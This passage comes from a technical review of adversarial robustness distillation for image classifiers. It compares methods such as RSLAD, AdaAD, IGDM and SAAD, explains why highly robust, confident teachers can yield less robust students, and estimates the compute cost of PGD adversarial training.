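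The argument for IAD does not fit ARD very well, because ARD's target is the teacher's output on the clean image, which can be correct even when the teacher misclassifies the attacked one. The argument applies more directly to methods that use T(x′) as the target. IAD's gains over ARD were also small. Under AutoAttack, IAD reached 48.66% and ARD 48.05% with the adversarially trained teacher, and 50.17% and 49.92% with the TRADES teacher.

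**RSLAD.** Robust soft label adversarial distillation, from Zi and colleagues, removes the correct label from both losses. Its attack searches for the point where the student's output differs most from the teacher's clean output, which can find changes that a cross-entropy attack misses. If the attack moves the student's output from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.05 and 0.25 in the car example, the cross-entropy with the correct class stays the same, but the KL divergence from the teacher's clean output rises from zero to 0.19.

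The outer loss uses the teacher's output on the clean image as the target for both the clean and the attacked image. Zi and colleagues fix the temperature at 1. They found that robustness rose quickly until the clean and attacked terms had equal weight and then changed little, with the best result when the attacked term had five times the weight of the clean one.

Huang, Chen and colleagues proposed **adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD)** in 2023. Lee and Chung summarise its losses as the same KL divergence for both the attack and training, with the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target. The attack searches within the perturbation budget for the image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, and training reduces that difference. Each attack step therefore needs gradients through both networks, which makes it slower when the teacher is large.

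ARD and RSLAD train the student to keep its output constant around each image, even where the teacher's output changes, while AdaAD trains it to copy those changes. Copying them may be easier for the student, but it also learns the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher classifies an attacked image of a car as a truck, the training target is mostly "truck".

**IGDM.** Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, add a term that can go with any of the other methods. It compares how the two networks' outputs change between x − δ and x + δ. If a network f is close to linear in this region, then

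$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\left(\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x}\right)^{T}\delta$$

so matching the differences matches the slopes in the direction of the attack, without computing either network's input gradient for the loss. D can be a KL divergence or an ordinary distance, and Lee and colleagues found almost no difference between the choices.

KDIGA, the gradient-matching form of clean distillation, had a similar aim. It matches the gradient of a single number, the cross-entropy, in all pixel directions. IGDM matches the changes in all the class outputs, but only along one direction at a time, the one in which the student is currently weakest. The attack changes during training, so training covers many such directions.

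The linear approximation is also more plausible here than it was for KDIGA, because adversarial training tends to make networks smoother. For three robust CIFAR-100 teachers, Lee and colleagues found that the approximation left between 1.2% and 1.6% of the output on a noisy image unexplained. This share also stayed small for students during adversarial distillation, while it grew steadily in ordinary training. However, they tested with random noise of up to 8/255, and a network could be less linear in the direction of an attack.

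### Several teachers

All the methods in the table use one teacher to guide the student on both clean and attacked images, so the student may inherit a robust teacher's lower clean accuracy. Multi-teacher adversarial robustness distillation (MTARD), which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses several teachers for one student. Lee and Chung place it among the methods that try to ease the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness by using several teachers.

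Zhu and colleagues tested AKD², their name for an earlier two-teacher method from Chen and colleagues (2021). Half of its loss pulls the student's output on an attacked image toward an adversarially trained teacher's output on that image. A quarter does the same with an ordinarily trained teacher, and the last quarter is cross-entropy with the correct label. With a TRADES-trained ResNet-18 as the robust teacher, AKD² had higher clean accuracy than ARD (83.49% against 81.50%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (48.52% against 49.92%).

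The trade-off was better in larger networks. When the robust teacher and the student were both WideResNet-34-10 and the teacher was trained with plain adversarial training, AKD² reached 86.25% clean accuracy and ARD reached 83.39%. Their robust accuracies were almost equal, at 51.70% and 51.57%. These results suggest that an ordinary teacher can restore some clean accuracy, but that a small student may lose some robustness as a result.

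### RSLAD's comparison in 2021

Zi and colleagues compared the methods available in 2021 on CIFAR-10, using a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 as the teacher. The teacher had 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows results for each student's best checkpoint.

| Training method | ResNet-18 clean | ResNet-18 AutoAttack | MobileNetV2 clean | MobileNetV2 AutoAttack |
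|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.38% | 45.83% | 82.48% | 46.32% |
| TRADES | 81.93% | 49.23% | 80.57% | 47.17% |
| ARD | 83.93% | 49.19% | 83.20% | 48.34% |
| IAD | 83.24% | 49.10% | 81.91% | 48.40% |
| RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% | 83.40% | 50.17% |

For ResNet-18, ARD was no more robust than TRADES, which needs no teacher, although its clean accuracy was two points higher. RSLAD was the first method in this group with a clear lead in robustness. ResNet-18 trained with TRADES was 3.85 points less robust than the WideResNet teacher, and RSLAD closed 2.26 points of that gap. For MobileNetV2, RSLAD closed 3.00 points of a 5.91-point gap.

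A little of RSLAD's lead comes from its longer training. Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300 epochs, ARD and IAD for 200, and the methods without a teacher for 100. When they trained every method for 300 epochs, the best ResNet-18 checkpoints scored 49.50% for TRADES, 49.70% for ARD and 49.54% for IAD. RSLAD's lead over ARD shrank from 2.30 to 1.79 points.

RSLAD's robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Its ResNet-18 student had 64.11% accuracy on PGD examples made against a separate adversarially trained network and 57.90% under the gradient-free Square Attack. Both are higher than its 51.49% under AutoAttack, as expected if the white-box attacks work properly.

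An ablation on ResNet-18 separated the effects of the two losses, with 300 epochs for each combination:

| Inner loss | Outer loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

Changing only the attack added 0.65 points, and changing only the training loss added 0.24. Changing both added 1.79, about twice the sum. The attack may be more useful when the training loss penalises the same kind of change that the attack produces. But these are small differences between single accuracy figures. Goldblum and colleagues had also found earlier that a KL attack in ARD lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

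Zi and colleagues also tested whether to use the teacher's output on the clean image or on the attacked image. Training the student's output on the attacked image to match the teacher's output on the same image lowered AutoAttack accuracy only from 51.49% to 51.26%. Also using that teacher output to generate the attack lowered accuracy to 49.83%. Goldblum and colleagues likewise found that ARD worked better with the teacher's output on the clean image.

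These results seem to count against AdaAD, which uses the attacked image in both losses, but AdaAD has done better than RSLAD in later comparisons with favourable teachers. On CIFAR-10, for example, Lee and colleagues report 52.79% for AdaAD and 52.13% for RSLAD. The experiments do not show which target is better in general, because Lee and colleagues used a different teacher and the methods also differ in the clean term that RSLAD keeps.

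### How much depends on robust labels

A student's robustness under adversarial distillation could come from the teacher, from training on attacked images, or from both. To test how much the teacher's labels matter, Zi and colleagues used RSLAD to train the same ResNet-18 student with three kinds of soft label. One kind came from label smoothing, which uses no teacher and moves a fixed share of the probability from the correct class to the others.

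| Source of the soft labels | Clean | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinarily trained teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |

Robust labels gave 8.6 points more than labels from an ordinary teacher and 3.6 points more than label smoothing, so soft labels alone are not enough. How the robust teacher divides the remaining probability among the wrong classes, and how confident it is about each image, also appear to matter. Robust labels nearly eliminated robust overfitting, while the student trained with label smoothing lost four points between its best and last checkpoints.

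However, 42.87% is far above the 0.0% robust accuracy that clean distillation from a non-robust teacher had given students, so most of the robustness in this experiment came from training on attacked images. Plain adversarial training with hard labels gave a similar result over the same 300 epochs, with 44.73% at its best checkpoint and 40.99% at its last.

Goldblum and colleagues found the same pattern with ARD. MobileNetV2 students of two ordinarily trained teachers reached 44.61% and 42.51% accuracy under PGD-20, a little less than the 46.90% from adversarial training without a teacher. An ordinary teacher's target is still close to the correct answer, and ARD trains the student to give that answer throughout the area around the image, so the teacher does not have to be robust there.

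In the three-label experiment, replacing the soft labels also changes the adversarial examples, because RSLAD uses those labels in the attack as well as in training. Some of the 8.6-point difference may therefore come from a less useful attack. It is still reasonable to conclude that the attack on the student provides most of the robustness and that a robust teacher adds several points.

### Gains since RSLAD

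Lee and colleagues added IGDM to each of the main methods and tested ResNet-18 students with AutoAttack. The teachers' robust accuracy was 56.94% on CIFAR-10 and 38.83% on CIFAR-100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with IGDM | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 with IGDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 41.12% | 49.63% | 18.86% | 29.16% |
| ARD | 49.49% | 50.20% | 24.77% | 28.79% |
| RSLAD | 52.13% | 53.10% | 26.76% | 29.78% |
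| AdaAD | 52.79% | 54.02% | 28.06% | 30.32% |

The first row is the most informative about the mechanism. In that experiment, the student trains on the hard label and learns from the teacher only through the changes in the teacher's output between x − δ and x + δ. On CIFAR-100, this student was slightly more robust than one trained using ARD with IGDM and much more robust than one trained using ARD alone. Information about how a teacher's output changes near an image can apparently replace most of the information in the teacher's soft labels.

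IGDM also made the student's input gradients more like the teacher's. With AdaAD on CIFAR-100, the average cosine similarity between them rose from 0.567 to 0.643. Lee and colleagues found that students with better-aligned gradients were generally more robust, although this correlation does not prove that alignment causes robustness.

IGDM can also partly replace the teacher in the attack. When Lee and colleagues changed AdaAD to attack only the student, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 28.06% to 25.62%. Adding IGDM to this version raised it to 29.34%, higher than the original AdaAD.

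The gain on CIFAR-10 is less certain. Lee and Chung later compared AdaAD with and without IGDM, using the same teacher and student architecture as in the CIFAR-10 columns, and got 53.24% and 53.45%, a difference of 0.21 points instead of 1.23. The CIFAR-100 result is more consistent across the two papers. With another teacher, Lee and Chung found an increase from 23.15% to 24.81%.

Lee and Chung's method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), uses AdaAD with IGDM but gives more weight to images for which the teacher's predictions on the attacked versions are uncertain. With a teacher that suits the older methods, SAAD barely improves on them. The table gives AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 students, all distilled from a teacher with 57.71% AutoAttack accuracy.

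| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.57% | 48.78% |
| IAD | 84.64% | 48.67% |
| RSLAD | 84.12% | 50.58% |
| AdaAD | 85.10% | 52.43% |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 85.31% | 52.55% |
| SAAD | 85.78% | 52.69% |

In this comparison, SAAD improves on ARD by 3.9 points but on AdaAD by only 0.3. It helps much more with some highly robust teachers that work badly with the other methods. When the teacher had 73.71% robust accuracy, AdaAD with IGDM produced a student with 44.94%, less than the 46.46% that TRADES reached without a teacher. SAAD produced a student with 50.34%. Some of this gain may come from SAAD's averaging of the student's weights over the second half of training, which can reduce overfitting by itself.

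SAAD also had an advantage on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, it raised robust accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% compared with AdaAD and IGDM. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the increase was smaller, from 22.52% to 23.42%.

### Many students from one network

All these methods produce one student per training run, so a company that needs models for several devices has to repeat the process for each size. *ProARD* (Mousavi, Mousavi and Daneshtalab, 2025) instead trains one large network that contains more than 10<sup>19</sup> smaller ones, all with shared weights. A user gets a smaller network by leaving out some layers or channels. *ProARD* first trains the largest network with TRADES, then uses it as the teacher to train the others with RSLAD's losses.

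Training randomly chosen students from the start did not work well, probably because very different networks require conflicting changes to the shared weights. ProARD starts with students that differ from the teacher only in width, then also varies their depth, and finally varies the number of channels inside each block. On CIFAR-10, the most robust student this produced was 14 percentage points better than the most robust one from random selection with a ResNet-based network, and 5 points better with a MobileNet-based one. To find a student for a given device, the user runs an evolutionary search. A small network predicts each candidate's accuracy and robustness, so the search doesn't have to attack every candidate.

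Mousavi and colleagues compared ProARD's students with separately trained RSLAD students that take a similar amount of computation to run. On CIFAR-10, ProARD's ResNet student had 54.2% accuracy under PGD-20, against 52.6% for RSLAD, and its MobileNet student had 50.9% against 50.5%. On CIFAR-100, ProARD was slightly behind in both cases, with 25.9% against 26.5% and 27.8% against 28.7%. ProARD's students had more parameters than RSLAD's, and the comparison does not include AutoAttack, so these results show at most that the two approaches give similar robustness.

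The main benefit of ProARD is that it takes less compute to train many students. Mousavi and colleagues report that ProARD needs 60 times fewer GPU hours than RSLAD for 50 devices. The entire ProARD process would then take fewer GPU hours than a single RSLAD run, which is surprising because ProARD takes 660 epochs in total and Zi and colleagues trained RSLAD for 300. The comparison might include training a new teacher for each RSLAD student, which would not be necessary in practice. One ProARD run can still replace many separate runs, but the saving for 50 devices is probably well below a factor of 60.

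## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

Most of the teachers described so far were only moderately robust. Much more robust networks now exist, but they can produce less robust students. Zi and colleagues found this in 2021 when they used RSLAD to distill six CIFAR-10 teachers of increasing size into a ResNet-18. The student's accuracy under AutoAttack rose as the teacher grew from ResNet-18 to WideResNet-34-10, which is about 4.5 times as large as the student. It then fell with WideResNet-34-20 and WideResNet-70-16, although these teachers are more robust. They called this robust saturation.

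They attributed this to a capacity gap, in which a very large teacher computes a function too complex for a small student to copy. However, they trained the four smaller teachers themselves using TRADES and took the two largest from Gowal and colleagues, so the teachers differed in training as well as size.

### Teachers of the same size

In their paper on SAAD, Lee and Chung distilled each of 15 CIFAR-10 teachers from the RobustBench leaderboard into a ResNet-18 using six methods. The table lists nine of these teachers and the AutoAttack accuracies of the students distilled from them with RSLAD. For comparison, a ResNet-18 trained using TRADES without a teacher reached 46.46%.

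| Teacher | Parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 73.71% | 44.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 70.69% | 47.38% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 67.73% | 49.07% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 64.20% | 50.94% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 63.38% | 41.08% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 61.55% | 42.28% |
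| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 59.53% | 49.56% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 million | 56.94% | 52.21% |
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 55.54% | 45.33% |

The most robust teacher produced a student eight points less robust than the student of a teacher with 56.94% robust accuracy. Teacher size does not explain this. The four WideResNet-28-10 teachers have the same number of parameters, but their students' robust accuracy ranges from 41.08% to 49.56%. The ResNet-18 teacher has the same architecture as its student, so there is no capacity gap, yet the student is ten points less robust than the teacher and slightly less robust than one trained without a teacher.

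Lee and Chung call the capacity explanation incomplete, but the results for the 15 teachers partly support it. Three pairs of these teachers apparently share a training recipe and differ mainly in size, and in each pair the smaller teacher produced the better student. For example, the WideResNet-28-10 with 63.38% produced a student with 41.08%, while a small ResNet with 58.50%, trained with the same recipe, produced a student with 46.61%. A larger teacher may therefore be worse when everything else is equal, but the training recipe can easily matter more than size.

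### Confident teachers and overfitted students

The teachers that produced poor students had very confident outputs, with nearly all the probability on the correct class even for images attacked to fool the student. The usual measure of confidence is the entropy of the output, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, 2.30 for ten classes, when all classes are equally likely.

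Students of these confident teachers also overfitted. Lee and Chung connected the two findings through adversarial variance, which measures how much a student's predictions under attack depend on the particular images it trained on. They split CIFAR-10 into two random halves, trained a student on each half using the same teacher, attacked both students, and compared their predictions on each test image:

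$$\mathrm{AVar} = \mathbb{E}_{x,D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\bar{y}\,\|\,\hat{y}_D\right)\right]$$

Here $\hat{y}_D$ is the prediction of the student trained on data D, and $\bar{y}$ is the geometric mean of the students' predictions, rescaled to add up to one. For example, if there are two classes and two students give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the variance is 0.17. The variance is zero if the students agree.

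| Teacher (robust accuracy) | Adversarial variance | Student's fall from peak to final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 (56.94%) | 0.006 | 0.15 points |
| WideResNet-70-16 (64.20%) | 0.027 | 0.20 points |
| WideResNet-94-16 (73.71%) | 0.083 | 5.44 points |
| WideResNet-28-10 (63.38%) | 0.306 | 7.01 points |

The four teachers differ in more than confidence, so comparing them cannot establish that confidence is the cause. Lee and Chung therefore used a single teacher, the WideResNet-70-16 in this table, and mixed its soft labels with the correct hard labels. This makes the target more confident and changes nothing else. Adversarial variance increased with the share of the hard label, and higher variance went with more overfitting.

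One explanation for this is that a very confident soft label is almost a hard label, so distillation turns back into plain adversarial training, which is known to overfit. Consistent with this, ARD students of the WideResNet-28-10 teacher in the last row averaged 40.79% under AutoAttack, close to the 40.85% from plain adversarial training without a teacher.

### Transferable adversarial samples

Lee and Chung then asked why some teachers stay so confident on the student's adversarial examples. Their answer is that attacks on the student often have little effect on these teachers. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation found by attacking the student and $\delta_T$ the one found by attacking the teacher. An image is a transferable adversarial sample if

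$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\right) \ \ge\ \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\right)$$

In words, the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output closer to what an attack on the teacher would produce than to the clean output.

Suppose a teacher gives a clean photograph of a car probabilities of 0.8 for car, 0.15 for truck and 0.05 for carrot, and an attack on the teacher changes these to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If a perturbation made to fool the student changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their divergence is 0.105 from the clean probabilities and 0.023 from the attacked ones. The sample is transferable because the second divergence is smaller. If the perturbation instead changes the teacher's probabilities to 0.78, 0.16 and 0.06, the divergences are 0.002 and 0.170, so the sample is not transferable.

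A sample can be transferable even if the teacher classifies it correctly. A useful teacher's predictions become less certain on the student's adversarial examples but usually remain correct. Lee and Chung checked two teachers and found that both correctly classified more than 94% of the student's adversarial examples with the highest output entropy.

With the teacher that produced the best student, 98% of training images were transferable, compared with 20% for the most robust teacher and 15% for the WideResNet-28-10 that produced the worst student. Across all teachers, a higher share generally went with a more robust student, but the relationship was imperfect. The ResNet-18 teacher and the WideResNet-70-16 with 70.69% both had a share of about 37%, but their students differed by two points.

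Lee and Chung ran a more direct test with the most robust teacher. After 90 epochs of ordinary RSLAD, they split the training images into transferable images and the rest, then continued training on only one group. The 4,839 transferable images gave a final accuracy of 44.00%, slightly better than the 43.05% from the other 45,161, but continuing with the full set gave 44.42%.

It is less clear that transferability is the root cause. Lee and Chung measure it using attacks on the student, so the result depends on the student's training as well as on the teacher. When they made the training attack stronger, both the share of transferable samples and the student's robustness rose, but a stronger training attack can improve robustness for reasons other than transferability.

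### The SAAD weighting rule

SAAD keeps every image but gives the more transferable ones more weight. Checking the definition directly would require a separate attack on the teacher for every image, so Lee and Chung use the entropy of the teacher's output on the student's adversarial example instead:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, L_{\mathrm{AD}}(x_i, \delta_i), \qquad w_i = H\left(T(x_i+\delta_i)\right)$$

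$L_{\mathrm{AD}}$ is the loss of AdaAD with IGDM. If the output for one image is 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, its entropy is 0.11. If the output for a second image is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its entropy is 0.90, so the second image counts eight times as much.

Entropy is a fairly rough substitute for transferability. When Lee and Chung used it to separate transferable from non-transferable images, the area under the ROC curve was 0.772, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also prove a lower bound on the difference between the two divergences in the definition:

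$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\right) - \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\right) \ \ge\ H\left(T(x+\delta_S)\right) + \log m$$

where m is the smallest class probability in $T(x+\delta_T)$. They acknowledge that this bound can be useless for confident teachers, whose m is tiny. In fact it is never above zero for any teacher. With C classes, m is at most 1/C and the entropy is at most log C, so the two terms at best cancel. The bound therefore gives almost no theoretical support for the weighting, which has to be judged by its results.

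Compared with RSLAD, SAAD reduced adversarial variance from 0.083 to 0.039 with the most robust teacher, and reduced the fall in robust accuracy after its peak from 5.44 to 0.93 points. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher that had 63.38% robust accuracy, AdaAD with IGDM produced a student with 44.76% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding SAAD's weight averaging raised this to 48.18%, and the full method reached 50.35%, so more than half of the total gain came from averaging. Using the entropy of the teacher's output on the clean image as the weight instead gave 47.85%.

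A variant, SAAD-C, adds ordinary distillation on clean images, mainly those the teacher is confident about. It raised the same student's clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% and lowered its robust accuracy to 49.72%. This added loss term needs careful tuning, because increasing its coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered robust accuracy to 42.65%.

Choosing a suitable teacher still matters more than using SAAD. RSLAD with the teacher that had 56.94% robust accuracy produced a student with 52.21%, while SAAD with the 73.71% teacher produced one with 50.34%.

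### Images that a student cannot learn robustly

Transferability describes the failure but doesn't explain why confident labels do so much harm. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace the harm to a group of training images they call the robustly unlearnable set.

To find the unlearnable images for a given architecture, they trained 60 networks, using ten random seeds for each of six methods (plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers). They kept the checkpoint of each network with the highest robust test accuracy, then attacked it with PGD-10 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. An image is unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly.

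| Student architecture | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

Larger networks have far fewer unlearnable images, so most of these images are not simply mislabelled or corrupted. On CIFAR-100, the number also falls, from 14,727 for MobileNetV2 to 1,652 for WideResNet-28-10. The published figures for WideResNet-34-10 are identical on the two datasets, probably because of a copying error, but the trend holds without them.

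Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of a ResNet-18's unlearnable images and ran plain adversarial training. The network still reached nearly 100% robust training accuracy on these images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images instead greatly reduced robust test accuracy. The network evidently memorises the unlearnable images one by one and learns little from them that helps with other images.

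This memorisation coincides with a loss of robustness elsewhere. Between the best and last checkpoints of plain adversarial training, the network lost the ability to classify 10.21% of test images correctly under attack. The final network still classified over 95% of these images correctly when they were unmodified, but a smaller perturbation than before was enough to change its answer.

### The theorem about good and bad teachers

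Lee and Chung prove that this can happen in a simplified two-class model. Each input has several patches. One contains a signal that reveals the class, and the others contain random noise. In most training inputs, the signal is a feature u, which the student can use. In the few unlearnable inputs, it is a feature v, which the student cannot use because its weights are fixed at zero in that direction.

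Both teachers in the theorem are robust and confident on inputs containing u. On an unlearnable input, the good teacher gives each class a probability of 0.5 because it ignores v, while the bad teacher uses v and gives the correct class a probability close to 1. The bad teacher can classify more inputs than the good one, so it is bad only as a teacher for this student.

The difference appears in the gradient. If the student gives the correct class a probability $q_S$ and the teacher gives it $q_T$, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's margin for that class is

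$$q_S - q_T$$

Training proceeds in three steps:

1. The student learns u. Its predictions on learnable inputs approach the teacher's, so their gradients shrink toward zero.
2. On an unlearnable input, the student still gives a probability of about 0.5. With the good teacher, the gradient is about zero and little changes. With the bad teacher, it is about −0.5 and continues to push the student toward the correct class.
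3. Since the student cannot use v, it can satisfy the bad teacher only by responding to the random noise in that particular input. Its weights grow in the direction of the noise until it has memorised the input.

An attacker can then exploit the memorised pattern. The noise is spread over many coordinates, and the attacker can change each by ε, so the small changes add up to a large change in the student's output. The signal u occupies a single coordinate and cannot offset this change.

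According to the theorem, with high probability and after enough training, the student's robust error on new inputs containing u approaches zero with the good teacher but is at least about 1/2 with the bad one. A few unlearnable training inputs are therefore enough to ruin robustness on inputs the student could otherwise classify. Plain adversarial training succeeds when there are no unlearnable inputs, but otherwise it fails in the same way as distillation from the bad teacher, because hard labels are as confident as that teacher's labels.

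### How realistic the assumptions are

The model assumes that the student can never respond to v. A ResNet-18 has no such restriction and could perhaps learn a difficult feature at the expense of others. The shuffled-label test makes the assumption more plausible, since correct labels on the unlearnable images helped the network no more than random ones. But the assumption also reintroduces a form of the capacity gap. The student fails because it lacks a feature that the teacher has, and the teacher's confidence determines how much harm this does.

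That account does not cover every bad teacher. When Lee and Chung also distilled one ResNet-18 into another, a teacher taken from its best checkpoint reduced overfitting in the student, while one taken from the end of training made it worse. Both teachers have the student's architecture, so the overfitted one is probably confident because it memorised its training images. The theorem excludes memorisation by assuming that neither teacher responds to the noise. Confident labels from an overfitted teacher could still do the same kind of harm, but the proof does not show this.

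The restriction on attacks during training is a more serious problem. In the model, the training attack can only weaken or strengthen the signal patch along its own direction, while the test attack can change anything. The signal in an unlearnable input lies along v, and the student does not respond to v, so the training attack has no effect. The student therefore trains on these inputs as if they were clean, and nothing discourages it from relying on their noise. Real adversarial training attacks the whole image and would penalise reliance on such fragile patterns. Lee and Chung argue that failure in this idealised setting shows that the teacher's supervision is the cause, but the restriction seems to make failure easier to prove.

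The proof also assumes that the number of dimensions is at least on the order of the square of the number of training inputs, and that the number of unlearnable inputs is at most about the logarithm of the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 meets neither condition. Its 50,000 training images would require billions of dimensions, but each image has only 3,072 values. With that many dimensions, the proof allows about eight unlearnable images, while 5,217 are unlearnable for ResNet-18. The predicted pattern still seems to extend beyond these conditions. It appeared in a simulation with only 200 inputs of dimension 100, and on CIFAR-10 when Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable training images with unlearnable ones. As that share grew, students' robust accuracy fell further with a confident teacher but stayed stable with an uncertain one.

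Changing the perturbation budget is another test. A smaller budget makes robust learning easier, so there should be fewer unlearnable images and the choice of teacher should matter less. The table gives results for ResNet-18 students of four teachers, with each teacher identified by its entropy on the unlearnable images.

| Budget | Unlearnable images | Entropy 1.906 | Entropy 1.582 | Entropy 0.872 | Entropy 0.198 |
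|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 81.42% | 79.89% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 71.13% | 66.70% | 65.47% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 53.48% | 44.39% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 44.46% | 37.27% | 35.31% |

The gap between the best and worst students grows from 2 points at 2/255 to almost 14 at 8/255. This growth and the shuffled labels are better evidence for the explanation than the theorem is.

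### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

If confidence on unlearnable images does the damage, a user can check for it before distilling. Lee and Chung propose the following procedure, which avoids training 60 networks:

1. Train one reference network using plain adversarial training and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
2. Attack it on the training images and collect those it misclassifies. This set, U, stands in for the unlearnable set.
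3. Run each candidate teacher on the attacked images in U and calculate its average entropy:

$$H(U) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} H\left(T(x_i+\delta_i)\right)$$

4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 CIFAR-10 teachers, this average correlated with the student's final robust accuracy at above 0.9, and a reference network trained with TRADES worked about as well. The teacher's own AutoAttack accuracy correlated negatively with the student's robustness.

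High entropy alone cannot be enough, because a teacher that gave every class the same probability on every image would have the highest entropy and teach the student nothing. Lee and Chung considered only teachers that were more robust than the student could become without a teacher, and the criterion probably needs that filter.

They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The low-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% AutoAttack accuracy, had an average entropy of 0.059. The high-entropy teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71% accuracy, had an average entropy of 1.882. The table gives the students' final AutoAttack accuracy.

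| Method | Low-entropy teacher | High-entropy teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| IGDM | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

With the same teacher, the best and worst methods differed by four to six points, while changing the teacher made a difference of about ten. The worst method with the high-entropy teacher beat the best method with the low-entropy one.

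Early stopping would remove part of this difference. Under PGD-20, students of the low-entropy teacher finished at 42.46% on average, 7.23 points below their peak, while students of the high-entropy teacher finished at 54.97%, only 0.53 points below theirs. The gap was about 12.5 points at the end of training but about 6 at the peak, so late overfitting accounts for roughly half of it. The rest might come from memorisation that began before the peak, or from other differences between the two teachers.

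### Datasets and scale

The evidence comes from experiments on small images. Lee and Chung identified unlearnable sets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In Tiny-ImageNet, 25,391 of the 100,000 training images were unlearnable for a small ResNet. The comparison of 15 teachers, the shuffled-label test, the five-method comparison and the correlation for 19 teachers all use CIFAR-10. The students are convolutional networks with a fixed list of classes.

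None of these experiments is at CLIP's scale, where the nearest evidence comes from ordinary distillation, without adversarial examples. *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025) tested distilled CLIP image encoders on answering questions about pictures and found that larger teachers brought only marginal and inconsistent gains. The teacher-student gap grew from 3.7 points with a CLIP ViT-B teacher to 6.64 with the larger ViT-L. This resembles robust saturation but may have a different cause, because robust overfitting cannot occur without adversarial training. The entropy criterion would also need adapting for CLIP, because a CLIP teacher's entropy changes with the list of texts it is given.

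## What adversarial training costs and when distillation saves compute

Training a network against PGD takes several times as much computation as ordinary training, because the attack has to run on every batch before the network trains on it. Clean distillation avoids this extra computation for the student, but adversarial distillation keeps the attack and adds the computation needed to run a teacher.

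### The K+1 rule

In ordinary training, each weight update takes one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. PGD-K training adds K attack steps before each update, and each step needs its own forward and backward pass to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, so an update takes K+1 pairs of passes instead of one. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) state this rule in *Adversarial Training for Free!* and apply it to earlier ImageNet models, where training against 10-step and 30-step attacks took 11 and 31 times as much computation as ordinary training.

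The rule treats all backward passes as equally expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, count more finely. A backward pass that computes only the pixel gradient costs about as much as a forward pass, while one that computes the weight gradients costs about twice as much. With one forward pass as the unit, ordinary training costs 3 per image and PGD-K training costs 2K + 3, so the ratio is

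$$\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

For K = 10, this is 7.7 instead of 11. TRADES needs extra passes on the clean image, which bring its compute to 27 units, or 9 times that of ordinary training.

The training times that Shafahi and colleagues measured for a wide ResNet lie between the two estimates:

| Training | K+1 rule | Finer count | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-7, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
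| PGD-7, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 5.7 | 6.9 |

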